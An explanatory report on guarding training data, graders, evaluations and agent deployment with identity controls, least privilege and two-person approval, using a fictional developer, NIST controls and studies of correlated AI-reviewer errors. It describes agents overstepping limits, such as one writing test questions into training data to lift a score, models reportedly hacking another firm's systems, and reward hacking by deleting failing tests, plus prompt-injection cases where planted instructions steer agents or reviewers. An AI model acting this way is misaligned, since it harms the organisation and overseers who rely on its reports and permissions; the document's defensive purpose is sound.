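# Identity and least-privilege controls over training data, evaluations and the deployment of AI agents

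## The decisions to protect and the identities that can make them

An AI agent is a system in which a model, usually a large language model, pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through tools, such as a web browser, a database or a command line on a company server. Access control is the part of computer security that determines which people and programs may read or change which things. An organisation that builds AI agents needs it for the usual reasons, such as keeping customer records private, but also because a few decisions during development shape how an agent behaves afterwards. Anyone who can make one of those decisions can change the agent without touching the finished product.

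### How an agent comes to exist

Staff and programs gather text, code, conversations and worked solutions in a working area, clean them, and copy some of the result into the store that training runs read from. Moving something from a working area to the place where it is really used is called promotion, and for data, the decision to protect is whether to approve that move. A bad file does little harm in the working area, but once training has adjusted the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine how it responds) to fit the file, deleting it no longer removes its influence. The reliable remedy is to retrain from an earlier point, which is expensive for a large model.

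Later in training, developers use rewards: the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader is the program, model or person that determines whether an answer is correct or earns reward, so the decision to protect here is what the grader rewards. If a grader for coding tasks checks only that no test fails, a model that deletes the failing test scores as well as one that fixes the bug, and after many rounds the model has a habit of deleting tests. Someone with permission to edit the grader could produce the same habit on purpose.

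Next the developers evaluate the model by running it on a set of tests and comparing the results with pass marks. Whoever chooses the tests and sets the marks can change what the organisation believes about the model without changing the model itself, and everyone who later decides on a release relies on that belief.

Developers usually release a model in two steps, first to staff and then to customers. A timeline in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, marks its model Claude Mythos Preview twice, once for internal access and once for release. Approving a model for internal use already affects the next model, because staff use the new model to work on its successor's data, tests and code.

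Last, somebody connects the model to tools, which in practice means giving it a credential (a password, key or token that other systems accept). The credential lets the model act directly, instead of only producing text that a person may or may not act on. Anthropic describes an incident in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the cluster, the pool of machines that runs the training. Claude worked through the running jobs, tested one environment setting at a time, found the debugging flag that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. That took about two hours instead of the two to three days Anthropic would normally expect.

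The result was good, and it also shows that the stages form a loop. A released model with cluster access can affect training, an early stage in producing the next model. An organisation that controls only people's direct access to its training runs leaves access through its agents unguarded.

### Who, or what, is acting

An identity is an account or credential that a person or piece of software acts under and that other systems recognise. Authentication proves which identity is making a request, and authorisation determines what that identity may do. The older word for an identity is "principal". Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defines a principal as the entity that receives authorisations, and therefore as "the unit of accountability".

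Five kinds of identity turn up in almost any organisation that builds agents. The last three in the table are non-human identities.

| Identity | What acts under it | How it usually authenticates | Why it is awkward to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | One member of staff | A password plus a phone or hardware key | Permissions pile up as the person changes jobs |
| Contractor | One person from another firm | The same, or the other firm's login system | The contract ends and the account stays open |
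| Service account | A program that runs for months, such as one that copies data into storage | A stored key or certificate | No person logs in with it, so odd use is easy to miss |
| Build job | A short automatic task that tests and packages code after each change | A token that the build system issues for the run | Anyone who can edit the job's instructions can use its permissions |
| AI agent | A model working through tools | Its own credential, or that of the person it works for | What it does depends on what it reads during the task |

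The agent's row has two entries under authentication because organisations use two arrangements. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) explains that an agent gets its authority either by delegation from a user, on whose behalf it acts, or through an identity that the organisation issues to the agent itself. Delegation can make the agent's actions look like the user's. A separate identity keeps them distinct, but it can let users do things through the agent that they aren't allowed to do themselves. For example, a contractor who isn't allowed to edit a dataset might ask an agent to correct an entry in it. If the agent's own account has that permission, the edit goes through, even though both logins are genuine and the contractor never had the authority to make the change. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem.

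*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, focuses on this gap. It divides the parties to an agent's action into five layers: the human user, the organisation that runs the agent, the main agent that plans the work, any sub-agents it starts, and the tool or system that receives the request. A valid token presented to the tool shows that a recognised agent is making the request, but not that the user delegated the action. The review proposes deciding whether to authorise each tool call when the agent makes it, instead of relying on a broad credential granted when the agent starts. It acknowledges that none of the underlying principles is new.

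### Two rules from 1975

Two of the principles come from Saltzer and Schroeder's paper. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and user should work with the smallest set of permissions the job requires. In current practice, the rule also means that an identity holds a permission only for as long as it needs it.

Organisations endorse this rule far more often than they follow it. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud systems in which identities used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, the code-hosting service, in which 99.8% had more permissions than they needed. Some of the unused permissions in the vendor's analysis may still be necessary in an emergency, but the gap between permissions held and permissions used is too wide for emergencies to explain much of it.

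The other rule is separation of privilege. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege* (2005) reprints the passage, which compares a lock that needs two keys with a lock that needs one. Once the two-key lock is locked, its owner can give the keys to different people, organisations or programs, after which "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open it. Organisations that apply the idea to their procedures usually call it separation of duties, meaning that no single identity can carry a sensitive change through from start to finish. The most familiar form is two-person approval, where a change takes effect only after someone other than its author has approved it.

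Least privilege and a second person's approval address different risks, so even a strict version of one doesn't make the other unnecessary. Suppose an engineer's account can only prepare training data and promote it, which is all her job requires. The account satisfies least privilege, but a thief who gets into it can still promote a poisoned dataset. Suppose instead that every promotion needs a colleague's approval, but the account can also read customer conversations because of access left over from an old project. The thief can't promote anything alone but can still steal the conversations. Cutting permissions reduces the number of things one identity can do, while requiring a second person's approval protects the dangerous actions that remain because somebody's job requires them.

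### Four ways a decision goes wrong

The same engineer's account can illustrate the main kinds of misuse. In each, a dataset that should have been kept out of training gets in.

- An outsider steals her credential and promotes a file of his own.
- She does it herself, out of a grudge or for money.
- She picks the wrong folder and promotes the answers to next month's evaluation, so the model later scores well on questions it has already seen.
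- She asks an agent to raise the model's score on a mathematics test. The agent finds that it can write to the training store and adds the test questions. Nobody told it to, and it does raise the score.

Authentication stops none of these four cases, because the thief presents a valid credential and the user is genuine in the others. If the agent works under the engineer's own account, an audit log that records only the account name and the action will show the same entry for all four.

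Saltzer and Schroeder's phrase covers three of the cases fairly well: deception for the thief, breach of trust for the insider, and accident for the wrong folder. It fits the agent less well. The agent deceived nobody about who it was, and "accident" is a strange word for a step it chose because the step served the goal. An attacker can also make an agent go wrong. Parkinson and colleagues describe a reported case in which a malicious instruction, planted in a public code repository, steered a user's agent into reading that user's private repositories and publishing them. Models can also misbehave without an attacker. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paused some training because it found that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets.

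Requiring a second approval protects against an agent only if the agent cannot give both approvals and the other approver actually reviews the request. There is some reason to doubt that approvers do this. One vendor, again cited by Parkinson and colleagues, found that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been sensible, so the figure does not prove carelessness, but it does suggest that asking the person who wants the task finished is a weaker check than asking someone with no stake in it.

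### How much of the work agents now do

This matters more because agents do a substantial part of the work inside AI laboratories. Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on that share, though they are self-reported.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026. Before the coding agent Claude Code launched as a research preview in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. For access control, though, quantity is the relevant measure, because a person or system had to allow every merged line into the codebase.

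More and more, the reviewer is another copy of Claude. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge, while engineers direct and review the work. The company estimated in retrospect that such a review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which is useful but leaves about two thirds uncaught. The 1975 passage allows a distinct program to hold the second key, but it is doubtful that two copies of one model are very distinct, since they could easily miss the same flaw.

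In September 2026 Anthropic added three regular measures, described in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The main figure was the share of Anthropic's AI research and development work that Claude "leads", which was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which comes from the research organisation Epoch AI and runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. "Leads" is AL4, which means a person gives a broad instruction and supervises while the AI does most of the task itself. Anthropic placed none of the measured work at AL5. At AL4 the agent finds many of the steps itself, so its permissions largely determine which steps it can take.

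About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. According to Mint, an automatic monitor checks every action before it takes effect, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions that month, which works out to more than 21,000. Those blocks include any false alarms and exclude whatever the monitor missed, so they don't give a rate of misbehaviour. A separate system checks finished work and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a human.

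*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) found that by August, interactive agents, which employees direct in a session, were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports two further findings from the same study. The first is that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, which makes agent hours an unreliable measure of work. They are a better measure of exposure, because a waiting agent keeps its permissions unless somebody withdraws them. The second is that managers and other non-engineers now write and deploy code, so a job title has become a poorer guide to the permissions its holder needs.

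Outside checking has only begun. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to internal data and staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was developing its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also found that researchers use the models mainly as assistants rather than replacements, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. This supports the general picture of heavy use under human direction, but it only weakly supports any particular number, because METR was studying speed and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, whose reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026),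 accepted that the redactions make the work harder for others to check, but defended them as a way to avoid giving other developers a roadmap for going faster.

The number of agents also doesn't determine how many identities they run under, which matters more for control. Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "protection group" for a principal that several individuals share. If 30,000 agents shared a single service account, an investigator couldn't tell from the account name which of them had changed a file. Anyone estimating the blast radius (everything that misuse of one identity could damage or change) from a single agent's task would greatly underestimate it. Cutting off the agent at fault would also stop the other 29,999. Giving each agent its own identity reduces these problems, but somebody then has to issue, limit and cancel 30,000 identities, many of them for tasks that last an afternoon.

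## Listing who can change what and dividing the rights

Issuing, limiting and cancelling identities all depend on knowing what each one can change today. A review that starts from the things worth protecting and traces every identity that can access them will also find forgotten accounts. A review of the account list would miss these, because the list includes only the accounts somebody remembers.

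### Taking the inventory

OWASP's *General controls*, free guidance from a software security nonprofit, has a usable first list of assets: training, validation and test data; the model's weights; the training settings; data and models from outside sources; and text that software automatically adds to the model's input. That text includes the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation. The list has no separate entries for graders, pass marks or tool credentials, so a company that trains agents needs to add them.

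From there the work has five steps.

1. Write down each asset that could change the agent's behaviour or the organisation's picture of it. Give separate lines to things that live in separate places, as test questions and pass marks often do.
2. Open the permission settings of the system that stores the asset and record every identity that can write to it, expanding each group into its members. Activity logs are a poor substitute, because a job that runs once a quarter may not appear in last month's log at all.
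3. Add every identity that can approve a change to the asset.
4. Add every identity that can borrow the power of one already on the list. It might reset that identity's login, impersonate it, rewrite the instructions it follows or edit the permission settings themselves.
5. Next to each identity, write the name of a person who answers for it and the present reason for its access. Where nobody can supply a reason, withdraw the access.

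The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks for a similar record of hardware and software in its catalogue of security controls, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020). Under optional additions to the catalogue's inventory control, CM-8, an organisation names the people accountable for each component and updates the list whenever it installs or removes something. NIST also warns that virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, can be hard to monitor because they disappear from the network when idle. Agents that start for one task and then stop pose the same difficulty.

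### A fictional developer

Marlow is an invented company of 40 people that trains an agent to answer customers' questions. Its inventory covers 20 assets and eight identities. Two of these are AI agents, a research agent that works on data and code and a support agent left over from a pilot. In the table, W means an identity can change the asset, and A means it can approve a change, whether its own or somebody else's. The bottom row comes from step 4.

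| Asset | Data engineer | Research lead | Evaluation lead | Platform administrator | Labelling vendor | Build job | Research agent | Pilot agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Collected data | W | – | – | – | W | – | W | W |
| 2. Cleaned data | W | – | – | – | – | – | W | W |
| 3. Approved training store | W A | – | – | – | – | W | – | W |
| 4. Human ratings of answers | W A | – | – | – | W | – | – | W |
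| 5. Grader code | W | W A | – | – | – | – | W | – |
| 6. Grader model's instructions | W | W A | – | – | – | – | W | – |
| 7. Training code | W | W A | – | – | – | – | W | – |
| 8. Training settings | W | W A | – | – | – | – | W | – |
| 9. Hidden test questions | W | W | W A | – | – | – | W | – |
| 10. Reference answers | W | W | W A | – | – | – | W | – |
| 11. Scoring program | W | W | W A | – | – | – | W | – |
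| 12. Pass marks | – | W | W A | – | – | – | – | – |
| 13. Base model from outside | – | W A | – | – | – | – | W | – |
| 14. Candidate model files | – | W | A | – | – | W | – | – |
| 15. Released model files | – | – | A | W | – | W | – | – |
| 16. Setting that picks the live model | – | – | A | W | – | W | – | – |
| 17. System prompt | – | W A | – | – | – | W | – | W |
| 18. List of permitted tools | – | – | – | W A | – | W | – | – |
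| 19. Tool credentials | – | – | – | W A | – | – | – | – |
| 20. Audit log | – | – | – | W | – | – | – | – |
| Identities it can take over | Build job | Build job, research agent | None | All seven others | None | None | Build job | None |

Before the inventory, Marlow's managers believed that only the data engineer could change the approved training store. Step 2 of the inventory adds the build job and the pilot agent to that list. The research lead and the research agent can't write to the store, but they can edit the training code, which contains the build job's instructions. The platform administrator can reset any login. Reading the settings was enough to establish that six of the eight identities can change the store, directly or indirectly.

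The unexpected access at Marlow is of a common kind. The data engineer moved from the research team last year but stayed in that team's group, so she can still edit seven assets (rows 5 to 11) that she no longer works on. Somebody added the research agent to the same group on its first day. Anyone who checks only the permissions set on individual accounts will miss both.

People tend to overlook build jobs because they think of them as machinery. NIST notes that when software runs with more privileges than the people who start it, those people may indirectly gain privileges that nobody assigned them. At Marlow, the research agent may gain privileges this way too, since it can rewrite what the build job does.

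Thirty raters at the labelling vendor share one login. Marlow can't tell which of them changed a rating, and the vendor can give the password to someone else without telling anybody. NIST's catalogue counts contractors as organisational users, so the raters belong on the list even though the vendor employs them.

The worst find is Marlow's pilot agent, which can write to all the training data. *Governing AI Agent Identities* (Borah, 2026) gives an illustrative example of how such accounts come about. A company ran a two-week trial of a support agent and created its token from an existing integration role. The agent stayed after the trial ended, and nobody narrowed the token to the one lookup the agent performed. When a customer's ticket contained a hidden instruction to fetch someone else's details, the token allowed it because it covered the entire customer table. Borah works for a company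 that sells agent security, but an account can end up like this without any unusual bad luck.

An inventory also goes stale. Borah says that non-human identities outnumber human ones by more than 50 to 1 in many enterprises, which is too many for a quarterly review, and that most programmes stop once they have a count. A count alone protects nothing, because somebody needs the owner and the reason from step 5 to take access away. Collecting these is slow because it means asking other teams, so it's easiest to do it when creating the identity.

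Agents make it more urgent to remove leftover permissions. An agent that tries every available route to a goal may find within hours a stray permission that an employee might not notice for years. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that in October 2026 NIST and two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, advised organisations that train or evaluate agents to expect them to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently.

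### Four rights for each decision

On 14 of Marlow's 20 assets, one identity can both make a change and approve it. Removing leftovers won't cure that, because the research lead really does need to work on graders and the evaluation lead on tests. The cure is to stop treating "can change the grader" as one permission and divide it into four:

- propose, which means preparing a change in a working area where it has no effect
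- approve, which means allowing that exact change to take effect
- carry out, which means putting the approved change where the organisation really uses it
- inspect, which means checking afterwards that what changed is what somebody approved

A workable default is to give each right to a different kind of holder. Anyone, including an agent, may propose a change. A named person outside the team that gains from the change approves it. A service account with narrow permissions carries out only what that person approved, and someone else inspects it.

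Everyone, including agents, can be allowed to propose changes because a proposal alone does nothing. Barring agents from proposing would remove most of their usefulness and add little safety. The approver has to be outside the team that gains from the change, because a research team under pressure to raise a score is badly placed to judge data that raises it. A service account applies the approved change, so no person or agent needs standing write access to the live version.

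At Marlow, a security officer with read-only access could inspect all of the following decisions.

| Decision | Who gains | Who approves | What carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add data to the training store | Research team, whose scores may rise | Evaluation lead | An account that can only copy approved files into the store |
| Change a grader | Research team | Evaluation lead | An account that can only install approved graders |
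| Lower a pass mark | Research and sales, who want the release | Head of customer support, whose staff deal with the failures | An account that can only update evaluation settings |
| Release a model | Research and sales | Evaluation lead | An account that can only switch the live model |
| Connect a tool | The team that wants the agent to do more | Owner of the system the tool opens | An account that can only issue that credential |

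This default can be tested against the four misuses of a data engineer's account. A thief with her password, or the engineer herself if she turns against the company, can now only propose a poisoned dataset. An agent that tries to get the test questions into the training data can only propose adding them. If the engineer submits the wrong folder, it goes to an evaluation lead, who should recognise her own questions. In all four cases, the outcome now depends on whether the evaluation lead checks what was proposed.

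She also has to review the exact file that will go in. If the service account copies whatever is in a folder, someone can get a clean file approved and then swap it for another. The approval should include the file's fingerprint, a short code that is calculated from the file's contents and changes if anyone alters a single character. The service account recalculates the code before copying the file and rejects the file if the codes don't match.

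The default has three weak spots. Since anybody can propose, an attacker who takes over the evaluation lead's account needs only one more ordinary account to get a change through, so her login needs the strongest protection in the company. The service account is only as restricted as its instructions, so these must be stored where proposers can't edit them. The platform administrator defeats the scheme if he can reset the evaluation lead's password, approve a change as her and then delete the entry from the audit log. Changes to permissions therefore need the same four-way split as changes to data, and the log must be outside his control.

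### What NIST's catalogue asks for

SP 800-53 contains most of these ideas, though it predates the present use of agents. Three of its controls matter most here.

AC-5, separation of duties, requires an organisation to identify and document the duties that need separate holders, and to set access permissions to match. In the accompanying discussion, NIST says that people who administer access control should not also administer audit functions, but Marlow's platform administrator does both. NIST also tells organisations to consider all their systems together, because a violation can span several. The data engineer's permissions look tolerable in the storage system and in the code system, and the problem appears only when someone reviews both sets together.

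AC-6, the least-privilege control, covers both users and processes acting on their behalf, so it is easy to apply to an agent that works for somebody. Additions to the control include periodic reviews of whether each privilege is still necessary and a log of every use of a privileged function.

CM-5, access restrictions for change, requires an organisation to define, document, approve and enforce limits on who may change a system. An addition, CM-5(4), requires two qualified individuals to approve and implement changes to components the organisation chooses; CM-5 alone does not require two-person approval. Both individuals need the skill to tell whether the change is correct, and both are accountable for it. NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder.

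The wording of these three controls is current, as none of them is on NIST's list of changes for the catalogue's latest release, 5.2.0 of August 2025. Which of them apply depends on the system's security rating. STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, a third-party copy, places AC-5 in the moderate and high baselines, the starting sets of controls for systems where a breach would do moderate or high harm. It places CM-5 in those two and the low baseline. A company that rates its training system as low-impact can therefore follow the baseline and have no separation of duties.

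NIST is also preparing control overlays, which are selections from the catalogue with added advice for one kind of system. It plans five volumes: an overview and one each on predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and agents. The volume on predictive AI, which covers systems that forecast things such as machine failures, is the furthest along. In a January 2026 outline, NIST (2026) applies AC-6 to services and AI agents as well as people. It suggests giving each training pipeline and monitoring agent its own unshared identity, and limiting service accounts to specific datasets, model files and computing resources.

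NIST's proposed list of controls includes CM-5 (access restrictions for change) but not AC-5 (separation of duties). NIST calls the list incomplete and assumes that the organisation already applies the moderate baseline, which contains AC-5. Developers are therefore still expected to separate duties, but they have no AI-specific advice on how to do it.

NIST has been slow to produce a draft. It first aimed to publish one early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, then moved the target to April to June 2026 in its January outline. On 20 October 2026 it renamed the project, after an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. At that point the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed a concept paper and the January outline but no public draft.

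The volumes on developers and agents come last in the series. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, the developer volume would connect the catalogue to NIST's existing guidance on protecting model files and managing misuse. NIST plans to finish all five volumes in 2027 if resources allow, which is too late for anyone building agents now to wait for them. Organisations may adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

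### Whether an AI reviewer can be the second approver

Marlow's evaluation lead now has to approve many changes, and many of them come from agents that work faster than she can read. An AI reviewer would be an obvious way to reduce her workload. Whether it should count as a second approver depends on how often it makes mistakes on the same changes as the first approver.

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 5% of bad changes. If their misses are independent, both will miss 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, of bad changes. In general, if each misses a share *p* and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share that gets past both is *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*). A correlation of 0 means that one reviewer missing a change doesn't affect the odds that the other missed it, and 1 means they always miss the same changes.

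| Correlation between misses | Bad changes that both miss | Chance that the second catches what the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% |
| 0.21 | 1.25% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 47.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% |

The second row uses a measured value. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested ten language models as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. By the formula, five times as many bad changes get through at that correlation as would if the errors were independent. The correlation was higher among the most accurate frontier models, including models from different companies. In up to 28% of the comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another when the judges' errors were treated as independent, but not when shared errors were properly accounted for.

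Other work supports this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and found that this happens more among accurate models and among models that share a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors grow more similar as models become more capable, even after adjusting for the higher agreement expected between accurate models, and that harder questions explained little of this increase.

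Using a different kind of reviewer may not help much. For software that filters sensitive files, NIST treats two filters as independent if they use different code and different supporting libraries. Two models from rival companies would easily pass that test but could still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with models built to give verdicts and found that their errors were also correlated. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The study tested only two decision models, and some of the apparent errors may come from disagreement among the human raters.

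All four studies concern answers and grades. None measured how often AI reviewers miss the same poisoned dataset or sabotaged grader, so 0.21 is a rough guide at best. The true figure could well be worse for deliberate attacks, because an attacker who can run the same reviewer privately can revise his change until it passes. He can also hide an instruction in the file that gets both reviewers to approve it.

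There is still a good case for AI review, because it can cover every change at any hour, while people under the same load start approving without reading. Even at a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer nearly halves the misses. The assumed 5% miss rate is probably too low, though. Anthropic estimated that its own automated reviewer would catch only a third of a set of bugs, although these had already got past the checks in use at the time and so may have been harder to catch than most.

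A person can be a much worse reviewer than an AI and still add more than a second AI reviewer would. Suppose Marlow's evaluation lead misses 20% of bad changes, four times as many as the AI, but her misses are independent of the AI's. Together they let through 1% of bad changes, fewer than two AI reviewers whose misses have a correlation of 0.21. In practice her misses won't be entirely independent, because subtle changes are hard for anyone to catch, but they will be closer to it if she decides before she sees the AI's verdict.

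This arithmetic doesn't account for who controls the reviewer. If the research lead can edit the AI reviewer's instructions, he can make its miss rate for his own changes as high as he likes, and a second reviewer that he can edit adds no protection. An AI reviewer running under an account that the proposer controls shouldn't count as an approver, however accurate it is. NIST's wording for dual authorisation is stricter, since it calls for two individuals who are accountable for the change, and nobody can hold a model to account.

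An AI reviewer can reasonably replace a second person for changes that the organisation can easily undo, provided that neither the proposer nor the proposer's team can alter the reviewer. For changes that are hard to undo, it should only filter proposals before a human approver reviews them. Marlow could also measure how often its reviewers miss the same problems, instead of guessing. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes, and Marlow could use a batch of deliberately bad changes in the same way. Suppose the batch has 200 changes and two reviewers each miss 5% of them. On average, both would miss about half a change if their mistakes were independent, and about five changes if their mistakes had a correlation of 0.5.

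### Small teams, delay and the size of the consequence

A company of four people can't find an independent approver for every edit, and larger companies complain, with some reason, that approvals delay work. If Marlow's staff and agents propose 200 changes a day and each takes 15 minutes to review, the reviews take 50 hours. That would occupy about six full-time reviewers, who would soon start approving changes without reading them. Matching the level of approval to what a change could do reduces the load.

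| What the change could do | Examples at Marlow | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing outside a working area | Cleaning data, drafting a grader | None |
| Take effect, but easy to undo | Code that formats internal reports | An AI reviewer the proposer can't alter, with a person checking a sample the next day |
| Reach customers or be hard to undo | New training data, a release, a tool connection | One named person outside the team that gains |
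| Weaken the checks themselves | Graders, pass marks, permissions, the audit log, this table | Two such people |

If six of the 200 daily changes fall in the third row and none in the fourth, human review before changes are made takes an hour and a half a day. The grade should depend on the asset a change affects, not on the size of the edit. If it depended on size, an agent could avoid stricter review by splitting a large change into twenty small ones, and a one-character edit that lowers a pass mark from 90 to 50 would be graded as minor.

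This is broadly consistent with NIST's advice. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST published ten principles for agent identity on 27 October 2026. They call for giving each agent its own accountable identity, keeping its access minimal and temporary, and involving humans as the stakes rise. NIST concedes that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten.

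The four-person company still has to find someone to approve changes in the lower two rows. An adviser, an investor's technical partner or a paid reviewer at another firm can approve a dozen changes a month. If that is impossible, one person can make the change and an outsider can inspect the record within a day. This protects less than prior approval. It is acceptable for a system prompt but much less so for training data, because later inspection can't remove a poisoned file from a model already trained on it.

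Emergencies need a separate rule. Under NIST's general control on dual authorisation, as reproduced in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, organisations are to weigh the risk of requiring two people when an immediate response is necessary. One sensible rule is to let any one person on duty stop an agent, cut a tool connection or restore the previous version, which was already approved. Deploying anything new would still require the full number of approvers. For ordinary delays, an addition to NIST's change-control rules calls for software that flags proposals that have waited too long and blocks them until they are approved.

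## Approving training data and reward signals

Marlow's evaluation lead must now approve everything that goes into the training store before training begins. Her approval has little value if the model learns from material that never passes through the store, as most models do.

### What counts as training data

Six kinds of material can change a model's weights. The table gives an example of each from Marlow and shows who allowed it into training before the new rules.

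| Kind of data | Example at Marlow | Who has admitted it so far |
|---|---|---|
| Text collections | Help pages and forum posts from the web | The data engineer, who picks the sites |
| Fine-tuning examples | Sample conversations that support staff wrote | The data engineer |
| Contractors' labels | Ratings of which of two answers is better | Thirty raters on one shared login |
| Synthetic data | Practice conversations that another model wrote | The data engineer, who promotes whatever the research agent produces |
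| Reinforcement-learning tasks | A simulated refund request, with a grader to score the result | The research lead |
| Records of the model's own attempts | Every step the model took on a task, with its score | Nobody |

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. The stage that uses graders and rewards is usually called reinforcement learning. Each training example in that stage is an attempt the model made a few minutes earlier, together with its score. Marlow's inventory of 20 assets listed the grader but not the tasks or the attempts.

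A training run with 5,000 tasks and 64 attempts at each produces 320,000 attempts, too many for anyone to approve one at a time. People can instead approve the tasks, the graders and the environment in which the model works in advance.

Customer feedback belongs on the list too if it is used in later training. *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends that organisations give user feedback that goes into a model the same protection as training data. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote the guidance with CISA, the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK.

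### One approval from start to finish

Suppose the labelling vendor delivers 4,000 rated conversations. At Marlow they go through six steps.

1. The vendor uploads the files to a staging area, which training jobs have no permission to read.
2. The data engineer records where the data came from and what it is for: who produced it, when, under what licence, for which training run, and what it should change in the model. For synthetic data she adds the version of the model that wrote it and the instructions it received.
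3. A service account makes a read-only copy and calculates its fingerprint, or cryptographic hash.
4. A program searches the copy for duplicates, personal data, hidden instructions and passages that also appear in the tests. The evaluation lead reads its results and a sample of the conversations.
5. If she is satisfied, she signs the hash. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone can verify with the matching public key.
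6. When a training job asks for the data, the storage system recalculates the hash and verifies the signature. If either fails, the job gets nothing and stops.

The copy is made before the checks so that nobody can swap the file before the evaluation lead signs. Her private key should be on a hardware device that she has to touch, so that an agent working on her laptop can't sign in her name.

Marlow has the storage system refuse unsigned data because neither the research lead nor the research agent can edit that system. If the check were in the training code, either of them could delete it. Researchers still need to try out unapproved data, and they can do so in a separate area, as long as no model from that area can go to staff or customers.

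Most of these steps follow the agencies' guidance. NSA and its partners recommend keeping a signed ledger of data changes that people can add to but not rewrite, signing data when it first arrives, and making a new entry for each lasting change instead of overwriting the old one. They also recommend verifying the database's certificate at the start of a training run and, if that fails, aborting the run and auditing the whole database. Their guidance is less demanding on approval, since they recommend only that the person who made a change sign it. The signature proves who made the change but not that anyone else agreed to it. Marlow's fifth step adds a second person's approval.

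A hash proves only that a file hasn't changed since somebody calculated the hash, and the file may already have been bad by then. The guidance describes two attacks on web data, only one of which hashes can detect. Some large image collections are lists of links, so an attacker can buy a linked domain whose registration has lapsed and replace the pictures. Buying enough of a collection to poison it often costs about $1,000, and in some cases only $60. Hashes from the day the curator made the list will expose the swap. The other attack is to edit Wikipedia just before one of its twice-monthly snapshots, so that the snapshot includes the bad edit before volunteers correct it. By one analysis, that could affect up to 6.5% of Wikipedia, and a hash of the snapshot won't reveal the edit because it is calculated from the bad version.

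Text crawled from the open web has no trusted original to hash. The agencies suggest accepting material only when many separate sites carry it. They advise organisations that lack the resources for proper checks to avoid web-crawled data for now.

### Authority and honesty are separate problems

An approval can also be unsound even when the approver is named. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a group of authors sued Meta for using their books to train its Llama models. Internal documents filed in court record that some staff had misgivings about LibGen, an online library of pirated books, and that the AI team received approval to use it after the question was escalated to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. In June 2025 the judge ruled that training on these authors' books was fair use on the evidence they presented, but stressed that the ruling was narrow.

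Meta's approver held the highest possible rank, and there was enough of a record for outsiders to reconstruct the decision later. The approval would still fail Marlow's test, because the head of a company that wants better models gains from the data he approves. When the right to use a collection is disputed, someone whose job is to assess that right should also sign, and the record of origin should include the objections.

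Signing the data also does not protect training if an insider can change the code that uses the data. In October 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, said that an intern had maliciously interfered with model training that summer, according to TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024). TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that ByteDance then sued him in Beijing, claiming that he tampered with an internal project in June and July because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources. ByteDance asked for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), expenses and a public apology.

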